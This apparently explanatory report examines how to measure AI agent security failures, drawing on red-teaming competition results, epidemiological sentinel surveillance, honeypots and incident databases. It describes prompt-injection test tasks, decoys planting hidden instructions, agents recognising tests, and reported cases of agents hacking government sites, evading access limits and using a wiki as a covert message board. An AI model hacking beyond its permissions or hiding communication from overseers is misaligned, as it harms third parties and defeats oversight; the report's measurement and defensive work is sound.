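| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Another published or implied rate | 12.7% of sessions | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging |

The rates within each competition differ by a factor of four because they have different denominators. In the successor competition, participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it, so they mainly submitted promising ones.

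These data are good evidence that failures exist. Participants broke every model in both competitions, and in 2025 they made every model fail in every target behaviour. The data also support rough comparisons between models. In the successor competition, Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US standards agency NIST, whose AI centre worked on the successor, describes such competitions as a way to assess security under adversarial pressure.

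Participants in the competition could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world attack frequencies. But the average also includes many failed attempts, and a skilled attacker can reuse the ones that work. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on the competition's models, between 2.5% and 53% succeeded, depending on the model.

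The average rate also does not apply to each scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in about 60 of 12,000 attempts. If those failures had been spread at random over the 37 scenarios in the main competition, about 7 scenarios would have had none, but 24 had none.

The number of independent observations is also much smaller than the number of attempts. The 2025 competition gave some prizes for the total number of successes, which rewarded people for repeating an attack that worked. In the successor, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of activity. Successes there rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, but this doesn't mean that participants kept finding new types of failure. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

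The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass can range from close to zero to 100%, depending on what counts as a type of attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates within each combination of model and scenario. If every different text counts as a type, each type appears once within its combination and the estimate is 100%. The researchers also sorted the attacks into nearly 1,000 clusters, which they condensed into 27 strategies. If each strategy counts as a type, the estimate is close to zero, because strategies typically appear thousands of times. There could still be a 28th strategy, since condensing the clusters would have hidden rare ones.

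Repeated competitions could provide a better test. Researchers could fix a definition of a type, use one round to predict what share of the next round's successes will be of new types, and then count them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the successor between late 2025 and August 2026. But the models and scenarios change between rounds, and the volunteers may too. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling chatbots. If a later round has few new types, the reason could be that little remains to be found or that fewer skilled people were looking.

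## How would sentinel surveillance of agents work?

A count of new failures is hard to interpret when the number and skill of the people looking for them keep changing. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease. One of their solutions is sentinel surveillance, in which they choose clinics in advance, called sentinel sites, and have them look for cases in the same way every week.

Sentinel surveillance falls between passive reporting and random-sample surveys. In passive reporting, a health department waits for doctors and patients to report cases, much as AI incident databases rely on submissions. In a random-sample survey, researchers draw people from a list of the population and test them even if they feel well.

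### Flu visits in the United States

The CDC runs a sentinel network called ILINet for outpatient visits. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 health care providers report each week how many visits were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or sore throat. They also report their total visits, so the CDC can calculate the share that were for influenza-like illness. Total visits exceeded 124 million in the 2024–25 season. The Pennsylvania Department of Health says reporting takes most providers under 30 minutes a week.

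CDC weights each state's percentage by population and compares the national result with a baseline. The baseline is the average for weeks with little flu over the past three seasons, plus two standard deviations. For 2025–26 it is 3.1% nationally, but regional baselines range from 2.0% (Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska) to 4.5% (New York, New Jersey and two Caribbean territories). A reading of 4% would therefore be twice the baseline in Kansas but below it in New York.

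The network is good at showing when a flu season starts and how steeply it rises. It does not measure the share of Americans who have flu, because it misses people who stay at home and patients with other infections can have the same symptoms. CDC also warns that the data may over-represent some groups within a state. In 2021 CDC widened the definition of flu-like illness to include patients whose symptoms have a known cause other than influenza, so figures from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

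Participation also varies. In 2012, about 1,800 of more than 3,000 enrolled providers reported each week, according to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*. By 2018, CDC put this at about 2,200 of about 3,500. For its map of flu activity, CDC now recalculates each state's baseline every week from the providers that reported that week.

CDC treats public health laboratories differently from other laboratories because they often receive specimens that have already tested positive elsewhere, which makes their share of positives too high to represent the community. A security firm that examines only set-ups its customers already suspect would have the same problem.

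### Infections in the United Kingdom

In April 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) launched the Coronavirus Infection Survey with the University of Oxford and other partners to estimate how many people were infected, including those without symptoms. *External review by Patrick Sturgis* explains that the design relied on randomly selecting households from a list that covered nearly the whole population. To start quickly, ONS first invited people who had answered its earlier surveys and agreed to further contact.

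The survey recruited its first participant on 26 April and published results two weeks later. According to a timeline from NISS, an American statistics institute, 0.24% of people tested positive, which implied that about 136,000 people in England were infected. By the end of January 2022, ONS had enrolled about 585,000 people in 273,500 households across the UK.

The national testing programme counted positive results among people who sought a test, so its count depended on who had symptoms, who could get a test and who had a reason to take one. After England ended free testing for most people in April 2022, reported cases could fall even while infections rose. The survey could still measure how common infections were because it did not depend on people seeking tests.

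The survey had weaknesses too. About half of the people invited to the pilot took part, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *How do we know how many people have Covid-19?*. That is higher than usual, but they had already agreed to one survey and may have been more cooperative than average. ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, antibody and vaccination data, UK* (2021) specifies that the results cover private households and exclude hospitals and care homes. Measuring rare infections also requires large samples. At a rate of 0.24%, 10,000 random tests find about 24 cases, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.15% to 0.36%.

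| | Voluntary testing | ILINet | Infection Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides who is included | The person seeking a test | Clinics that agree to report | ONS at random, then the household |
| Denominator | People who sought a test | All visits to reporting clinics | People in private households |
| Most useful for | Finding individual cases | Timing and size of changes | Level of infection |
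| Main weakness | Moves with demand for tests | Level depends on the clinics | Refusals and excluded groups |

### Why chosen sites can track a trend and misstate the level

Suppose 10% of all agent deployments have a weakness, but only 4% of deployments at sentinel sites do, because the firms that volunteer are careful ones. A new attack technique then raises both figures by half, to 15% and 6%. The sentinel sites' data understate the level by a factor of 2.5 both times, but they show the relative rise correctly.

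This works only while the relationship between the sites and everyone else stays the same. If a new agent product spreads among firms outside the panel, the panel will miss its vulnerabilities. Dropouts can also create a false trend. Say the panel has 50 large firms, where 2% of deployments are vulnerable, and 50 small ones, where 10% are. If each firm has the same number of deployments, the panel's rate is 6%. If 30 small firms stop reporting, the rate falls to 4.3% although no deployment has become safer. CDC's weekly recalculation guards against this. A simpler precaution is to compare only the sites that reported in both periods.

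### A constructed example for agents

No public programme appears to run a panel like this for agents. The following design is invented, as are its numbers.

1. **Define the population.** Three vendors of coding agents list 40,000 active deployments on a given day. A deployment is one installed agent with its skills, MCP servers and permissions. Other vendors' agents are outside the population, and any published result should say so.
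2. **Draw deployments at random within strata.** The strata here are large firms, small firms and individual developers. If no list existed, the organisers could recruit volunteers to fill a quota in each stratum, but the result would then resemble ILINet and be better for trends than for levels.
3. **Fix the scanner version and the test tasks.** In one task, the agent summarises a web page containing a hidden instruction to contact a harmless address, and the deployment fails if the request arrives. The number of attempts has to be fixed as well, because agents behave differently from run to run. An attack that works 3% of the time has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 46% chance in twenty.
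4. **Scan on a schedule.** The organisers scan every month, on a day they pick at random so that sites can't tidy up beforehand.
5. **Record refusals, broken scans and clean results** as carefully as failures.
6. **Check a random part by hand**, including deployments that passed, to measure the scanner's errors.
7. **Report the result with its denominators.**

Suppose the first month produces these results, and the manual checks find no errors.

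| Stratum | Deployments | Invited | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 8,000 | 400 | 300 | 9 (3%) |
| Small firms | 20,000 | 800 | 400 | 24 (6%) |
| Individuals | 12,000 | 1,100 | 220 | 22 (10%) |
| Total | 40,000 | 2,300 | 920 | 55 (6.0%) |

Large firms are a fifth of the population but almost a third of the tested deployments. Weighting each stratum by its true size gives 0.2 × 3% + 0.5 × 6% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.6%. The organisers should publish both the unweighted and weighted figures, as the ONS did with the later *Winter Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Study*, so that readers can see how much the weighting changes the estimate. In a full report, they would state that 2,300 of 40,000 listed deployments received an invitation, 920 accepted, 55 of those failed, and the weighted estimate is 6.6% with a 95% interval of 4.9% to 8.3%. That interval treats the deployments as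 independent and covers only sampling error.

### How many deployments are enough?

To estimate a prevalence *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

deployments. If *p* is about 5% and the margin is 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 1,825. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

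The formula assumes that each deployment is independent, but one administrator may have configured every agent in a firm. If the panel takes *m* deployments from each firm, and deployments in the same firm have a correlation of *r*, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With 11 deployments per firm and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2, so the panel needs 912 deployments, from about 83 firms. If every deployment in a firm were identical, those 912 would provide only as much information as 83 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 4.7 points. Taking a few deployments from each of many firms is usually better. In the constructed example, doubling the variance would widen the interval to between 4.2% and 9.0%.

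Following the same deployments over time makes changes easier to detect. If prevalence is near 5% and the organisers test a separate sample of 456 deployments each month, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. If they test the same 456 both times and the correlation between a deployment's two results is 0.7, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points.

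A panel that finds no cases still puts an upper limit on prevalence. If the true prevalence were *p*, the chance of finding no cases in 300 independent deployments would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%, so the upper limit is roughly 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians often approximate this limit as three divided by *n*, the number of deployments sampled. The limit assumes that the scanner catches every vulnerable deployment. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

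### Refusals

The least secure owners can still refuse a random invitation. In the example, a quarter of large firms, half of small firms and four fifths of individuals declined. Weighted by stratum, those who declined represent 54% of the population. With no assumption about them, prevalence could be anywhere from 2.6% to 56.6%, before sampling error. If refusers in each stratum were twice as likely to fail as participants, prevalence would be 10.7% rather than 6.6%.

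Besides using the local yes-or-no scan and the random follow-up described earlier, the organisers can encourage participation by offering help with repairs. A vendor could also require participation by contract and choose at random which customers to scan.

### Sites that change because someone is watching

A firm that learns its agent failed a scan will probably fix it, and a firm that expects a scan may prepare for it. The panel then becomes safer than the population it is meant to represent. Withholding the results from firms would prevent some of this bias, but it would be hard to justify leaving a participant exposed to a serious flaw to keep the estimate accurate.

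A better remedy is for the organisers to replace a twelfth of the panel each month with newly drawn deployments, and to estimate how common vulnerabilities are from each deployment's first scan. If 8% of new deployments fail and 5% of those that have been in the panel for six months fail, the difference suggests how much membership changes behaviour, provided that vulnerable deployments have not left the panel at a higher rate.

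Agents may also notice a test. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI hacking tool that identified open-source decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when it did not. A coding agent might also recognise a test page it had seen in training. The organisers could keep a fixed core of tasks for continuity and add new ones each month. If agents kept improving on the old tasks but not on the new ones, they would probably be learning the test.

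### Scanner updates that look like trends

Suppose a panel reports 6% in June and 9% in July, after the scanner received new rules. If the organisers also run the old version in July and it flags 6.3%, only 0.3 points of the 3-point rise come from changes in the deployments.

ONS took a similar precaution in 2022, when it replaced home visits by study workers with remote collection. It compared the two methods before publishing combined estimates and found minimal differences, although the results matched less well for the East of England and some age groups.

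The organisers of an agent panel can keep copies of configurations and skills and rescan them with each new version of the scanner. They cannot keep a copy of a model that runs on its provider's computers, and the provider may change the model without changing its name, so last year's agent may no longer be available to test. Each scan record should therefore include the date and whatever model version the provider reports.

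### Confidentiality and other people's servers

A list of firms with exploitable agents would help attackers, so the organisers should keep names separate from results and delete the details once they have counted the results. A published table can also reveal which firms failed if some strata contain only a few firms. If two of three firms in a stratum failed, and the firms know who else took part, the one that passed can tell that the other two failed. The organisers could merge strata until each has at least ten firms, though the table would then be less detailed.

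Permission is a legal as well as a statistical problem, because many agents use other companies' MCP servers, and a customer's consent doesn't authorise anyone to attack those servers. The panel can still read the tool descriptions a server sends to its clients. It can also replace the server with a local imitation that returns planted text, to test how the agent responds. Any flaws in the real server remain unknown unless its operator agrees to a test, and the organisers should not record them as absent. If 10% of all deployments passed every test but depend on a server that nobody could examine, the upper end of the possible range for prevalence rises by 10 percentage points.

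### Decoys measure attacks

Some parts of such a system already exist. Researchers put honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users, on the internet to record what attackers do to them. In 2026, several teams ran honeypots that imitated model servers, agents or MCP servers.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy that imitates Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own machines. It also describes HIVE-AI, another team's decoy that imitates five kinds of AI service. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a single server built to pose as fourteen services, including an MCP server and the open-source agent OpenClaw. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on fourteen servers run by the fraud-detection company Vectoral.

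| Project | Decoys | Days | Requests | Requests per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 4 | 84 | 290,887 | 866 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 site | 20 | 16,682 | 834 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 1 server | 56 | 24,192 | 432 |
| Lenhard | 14 | 28 | 426,832 | 1,089 |

The operators know how many decoys they ran and for how long, so these are incidence rates with a known denominator. But most requests are not attacks. About three quarters of the requests Lenhard recorded were only for model lists, version numbers or similar details, and about 6% of the 11,312 addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. A few sources can also account for much of the total. One address sent 63,690 requests to Elzer and colleagues' simpler decoys, more than a fifth of everything they recorded.

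The unit of counting matters here as much as it does for skills. Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests that probed for MCP servers, but the table gives 2,161 as the number of addresses. The table also lists the share of requests as 1.4%, which would be about 6,000 requests.

The location of the decoys also matters. About 65% of the addresses that reached Elzer and colleagues' four decoys contacted only one of them, and 8% contacted all four, so a single decoy gives a very partial view. Hammouchi and Lenzini, who had one server, state that they make no claims about the wider population.

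Decoys can't be used to estimate prevalence, because their operators make them look vulnerable on purpose, but they could complement a panel. Suppose the panel found that 2% of the 40,000 deployments, or 800, left an MCP server open to the internet, and comparable decoys each received one exploit attempt every 20 days. Those 800 deployments would then face about 1,200 attempts in 30 days. This calculation doesn't estimate how many attempts would succeed. It also assumes that attackers treat real servers like decoys, which is doubtful if they can recognise decoys and skip them.

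### Are attacks on MCP servers increasing?

In autumn 2025 the security company GreyNoise ran three kinds of MCP decoy. Scanners found all of them within days, but nobody sent an attack specific to MCP. By August 2026, Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* described attackers exploiting two MCP-related flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many model providers. Hammouchi and Lenzini also recorded 601 requests from three addresses between May and July, all aimed at stealing credentials through LiteLLM's MCP features.

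This is good evidence that such attacks now happen, but it does not show how fast they have grown. The decoys imitated different software, and at least one of the flaws became known only in 2026. Using the same decoys on both dates would have given a cleaner comparison.

Measurements from unchanged decoys can still depend on very few attackers. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, an entry in a threat database, describes an MCP decoy whose activity rose from 39 tool calls in May to 877 by mid-July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 used the protocol, and only 24 exploited it. The news site Techzine reports that scanning for MCP servers made up 60% of attack traffic on another company's decoys by the end of January, apparently from a single campaign. Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, found that a new wave of probes for AI services, reported by a network of volunteer sensors,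 appeared to come from one address. Counting distinct sources or campaigns would give a steadier measure than counting requests, though attackers can rent many addresses.

Decoys are especially useful for showing how quickly attacks begin. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers tried to exploit a LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, and SecurityBrief UK describes a decoy OpenClaw gateway that attackers targeted within minutes or hours. A panel that scans once a month could miss a weakness that appeared, drew attacks and was fixed between scans. *Proof Over Prediction* also reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, but it doesn't give the number of decoys or the length of the deployment, so the total cannot be converted into a rate.

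### Decoys that look for attacking agents

Other decoys test whether the attacker is an AI agent. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in the login messages and command outputs of decoy servers. An ordinary attack program would ignore these instructions. A person might follow them but would need time to read, whereas the agents in their tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds. In about three months, they found 8 possible agents among 8,130,731 interactions. One of the 8 was probably a person, because the session had gaps of over ten seconds between commands.

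In a later count from the same project, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* lists 14 possible agents among 16.6 million interactions, and 3 of the 14 also passed the timing test. The rate of possible agents is still about one per million, but the use of attacking agents could have changed. The method detects only agents that obey hidden instructions, and Pasquini and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train and build agents to resist them. If the share of agents that obeyed fell from 50% to 5%, the number of attacking agents could grow tenfold without changing the count.

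Pasquini and colleagues use decoys that don't rely on hidden instructions. The decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as credentials, but first require the attacker to name its model or write a short text. Models differ in how they write, and the system identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still provided useful evidence. These were controlled tests with known attackers. On the open internet, the method would help estimate which models attackers use, but only among attackers that answer the decoys' requests.

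### Fleet telemetry

Security companies also collect data continuously from the systems they protect. Wiz reports that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software and 63% run self-hosted AI models. These figures measure how widely such software is used, presumably among Wiz's customers, not how much of it is vulnerable. Zenity acknowledges that customer data covers "a limited set of production environments".

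Network data does not always show whether an agent or its user made a request. HUMAN Security had this problem with requests it observed from publicly reachable OpenClaw gateways in February 2026. Calculating an incident rate per thousand agent runs requires separating the two, because counting user activity as agent runs would inflate the denominator.

A company with fleet telemetry is still better placed than most to start a panel. It knows how many systems it covers, can run the same scanner on all of them, and receives clean results without anyone having to decide to share them. Before its figures could describe agents in general, it would have to freeze a scanner version, check a random sample of the results by hand, and add deployments from outside its own customers.

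## What can AI incident databases show, and what should they record?

An incident database starts with failures that someone noticed and wrote about, whereas a sentinel panel would start with a list of deployments and look for failures among them. The database has no entries for agents that ran without trouble, so it provides a count of reported failures but not the total number of agents needed to calculate a failure rate.

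### How the general databases gather cases

Three public databases cover AI incidents of all kinds, and they depend mainly on what other people have already published.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from volunteers, and its editors describe the contents as public incidents rather than all known ones. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. It also found that 123 named people had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, mostly after happening to read an article. When a new article covers an event already in the database, the editors add it to the existing incident as another report.

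The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, automates this work. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its monitor takes clusters of related articles from a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles about the same event are likely to be recorded as a separate one. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, but its larger total partly reflects this method.

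AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also invites public submissions and filters them (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). It includes controversies as well as incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between an event and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the people who run the database have to find the report and judge it to be in scope. If half of the events that reached each filter got through, 1 in 64 would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is much more likely to get through than slow harm spread over many people.

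### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR), from September 2026, covers agents in more detail. It searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures and press reports, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, it compared identifiers, sources, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. It set aside another 52 leads because it could not retrieve a supporting source for them.

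AIR separates realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm is possible. The Replit database deletion counts as realized. So far as the compilers could document, no customer suffered from an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, so that counts as a demonstration. The distinction almost coincides with how each event became public:

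| Route to publication | Records | Harm realized |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% therefore depends mostly on the mix of routes. If researchers had disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities, with the same outcomes, the figure would have been 27% (186 out of 686), even though no agent had become safer.

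AIR's primary population is narrower, with 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Harm occurred in 81 of them, or 24%. One independent research site supplied 75 of the records, none with realized harm, and excluding that site raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, because they supplied half of the records but only 14 of the 81 harmful cases.

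The mix of routes can also make one kind of agent look more dangerous than another. This table, also for the primary population, shows how many records involved realized harm:

| Autonomy of the agent | All records | Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker | Disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
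| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Fully autonomous agents appear more than six times as harmful as assistants in the first column of results, but the difference nearly disappears within each route. Most assistant records come from researchers who showed that an attack could work, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous agents come from attacks or failures in actual use.

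AIR declines to estimate prevalence or incidence because it has no count of deployments or runs, its records come disproportionately from whoever publishes most, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. A single record can also represent either one victim or a malware campaign with thousands. AIR rules out using its 115 duplicates for a capture-recapture estimate of how many events nobody disclosed or found, because its sources overlap and are not random samples.

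### What the records can support

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of failure exists, but a quotation from a source proves only that the source made the claim. AIR rates 457 of its 487 records as high-confidence and the other 30, which rely on secondary reports, as medium.

The records can also expose gaps in tests. AIR compares its catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test hides an attacker's instruction in the output of a tool, and the tests cover only 3 of AIR's 12 kinds of system. AIR has 92 failures that involved no attacker, so an agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a database by mistake. But the number of records of each kind of failure depends on who reported what, so it doesn't show how many tests that kind should get.

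Drug regulators also receive reports without knowing how many people had the same reaction and said nothing. One of their methods, disproportionality analysis, looks for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Here is how it might work for agents, with invented numbers:

| | Reports of deleted data | Reports of other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 80 |
| All other agents | 60 | 840 |

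The reporting odds ratio is (20/80) / (60/840) = 3.5, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 6.1. The calculation doesn't require the number of users. If Agent A had twice as many, its counts of 20 and 80 should both double, and the ratio would stay the same. A general tendency to report Agent A's failures cancels out in the same way.

The ratio does not correct for a tendency to report one kind of failure more than others. If news coverage made people three times as likely to report Agent A's deletions, the ratio without that effect would be about 1.2. The ratio can also rise because a product improves. If Agent A's developer halved its other failures, the ratio would double to 7, even though the agent deleted no more data than before. A high ratio is therefore a reason to examine the agent's logs, not a basis for ranking vendors. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported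 by the media* also uses shares to describe how 14 themes gain or lose media coverage relative to each other.

### Is a count at least a minimum?

Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a "hard lower bound" on harm, because "the true harm cannot fall below what has already been recorded". This is correct if every record is true, describes a separate event and fits the definition. Their own case study shows what happens when records don't meet these conditions.

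They asked how many conversations with US users included a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor. Removing duplicates and general stories about the trend left three individual cases, with an estimated four instances of harm.

In AIID, the model found 12 matches for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Two entries accounted for nearly all of that total. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, not how many users a chatbot encouraged. Three other matches were reports of safety tests. A range estimated this way could be too high.

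In an appendix, the researchers make a weaker argument. They say so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts probably has fewer records than there are real cases. Suppose the database covers a fraction *c* of real cases and has an average of *k* records for each case it covers, counting false reports in *k*. The number of records is then *c* × *k* times the true number of cases, so it is a minimum only if *c* × *k* is no more than 1. With 77 records for three cases, *k* is about 26, so the database would have to miss at least 96% of cases for its count to be a minimum. That is possible, but it is an assumption about under-reporting that can't be confirmed from the count.

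The problem had little effect on their conclusion about conversations, because they used usage data to estimate the total separately. They estimated that conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough extrapolations from OpenAI's data to all chatbots, but they show how total harm can grow while each use becomes safer.

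AIR supports a more careful minimum. Its primary population includes 70 high-confidence records of realized harm, disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. If the sources are right and the curator found all the duplicates, at least 70 harmful events or campaigns have occurred.

### How much goes unreported elsewhere

Under-reporting varies so much between fields that AI researchers can't borrow a correction factor. For adverse drug reactions, Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. With the median rate, 100 reports would correspond to about 1,700 cases, but the middle half of the estimates gives a range of 560 to 5,000. Applying the median rate to the OECD monitor's three self-harm cases would give a total of about 50, fewer than the 77 entries that were supposed to be a minimum.

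By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, so the true number would be only about 1.1 times the reported number. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff provided 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

Even a mature reporting programme may not produce estimates of rates, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is an example. Pilots, controllers and others send it voluntary, confidential reports, and analysts merge those about the same event. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes NASA's warning that the reports cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend. NASA does treat the number of reports on a topic as a minimum for the number of events. This minimum is easier to defend than one based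 on news stories, because the people who file the reports usually witnessed the event.

### Comparing incidents with company filings

Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are another selective record of AI problems. They have to describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company that had provided or deployed the system had filings from both before and after the incident.

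In 950 of those cases (50%), neither the filings in force at the time nor the next filing mentioned that type of risk. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and false information, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. These harms rarely give anyone a claim against the company, so investors may have little reason to worry about them. The incident databases are instead biased towards events that interest the English-language press.

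Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings by type of risk, so one general warning about inaccurate chatbots can cover many later events. The 50% therefore does not mean that filings contain half of the incidents. The unmatched share falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 events, or 1.7%. This figure is the overlap in actual incidents, and it does not measure how many events companies know of that the press has missed.

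The unmatched share also fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, largely because companies began to mention more types of AI risk after ChatGPT's release. The drop is not evidence that their systems became safer. The sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### How hidden events come to light

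In September 2026, outsiders uncovered months of unauthorised activity by AI agents. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents using the wiki as a message board. Three days later, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cited six independent investigations that had found more than ten other sites the agents had used.

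*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a public website that scans web addresses for threats. Agents had apparently sent the site tens of thousands of queries to get around limits on their internet access. On three occasions, agents looking for ordinary data tried to hack the organisations that published it, including an Australian health institute. The research group Transluce published these findings on 23 September, more than six months after the first clear activity on 6 March. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive and reported failed attempts to hack two more government bodies.

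The Australian government learned of a related breach from the developer. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an OpenAI agent got behind the public portal for Medicare statistics, and Australian security agencies did not detect it. OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September in an email to a government department's generic address. ABC News dates the breach to 18 July, a delay of 54 days. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) dates it to June, a delay of at least ten weeks.

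These routes reveal different events. The scanning service's records include only agents that used the service, and Cable and colleagues cannot rule out successful attacks by other means. A developer can review only its own agents' logs, and it decides what to disclose. If an agent entered a website directly, the owner did not notice and the developer never checked, no database would include the event. Nobody can tell from the known cases how many such events there are.

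Long delays also distort trends. Suppose 100 events occur every quarter and 40% of them become public within three months. Soon after a quarter ends, the database will contain about 40 of that quarter's events, so incidents will seem to be falling. An analyst who knows the usual delay can correct for this by dividing 40 by 0.4, but this requires the dates of each event and its publication. It also assumes that delays have not changed, which is doubtful after a month in which many people started searching for old cases.

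### What reporting laws change

When a law requires incidents to be reported, journalists and volunteers have less influence over which ones are recorded. The table summarises three such laws. The American dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2026 in the original timetable |
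| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other cases |
| Recipient | State emergency office | State authorities | National authorities |

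The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so the original EU date may not apply.

These laws will probably add few agent incidents to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two American laws apply to a handful of developers and that none of the three requires authorities to publish the reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but its emergency office must publish anonymised, combined information annually from 2027.

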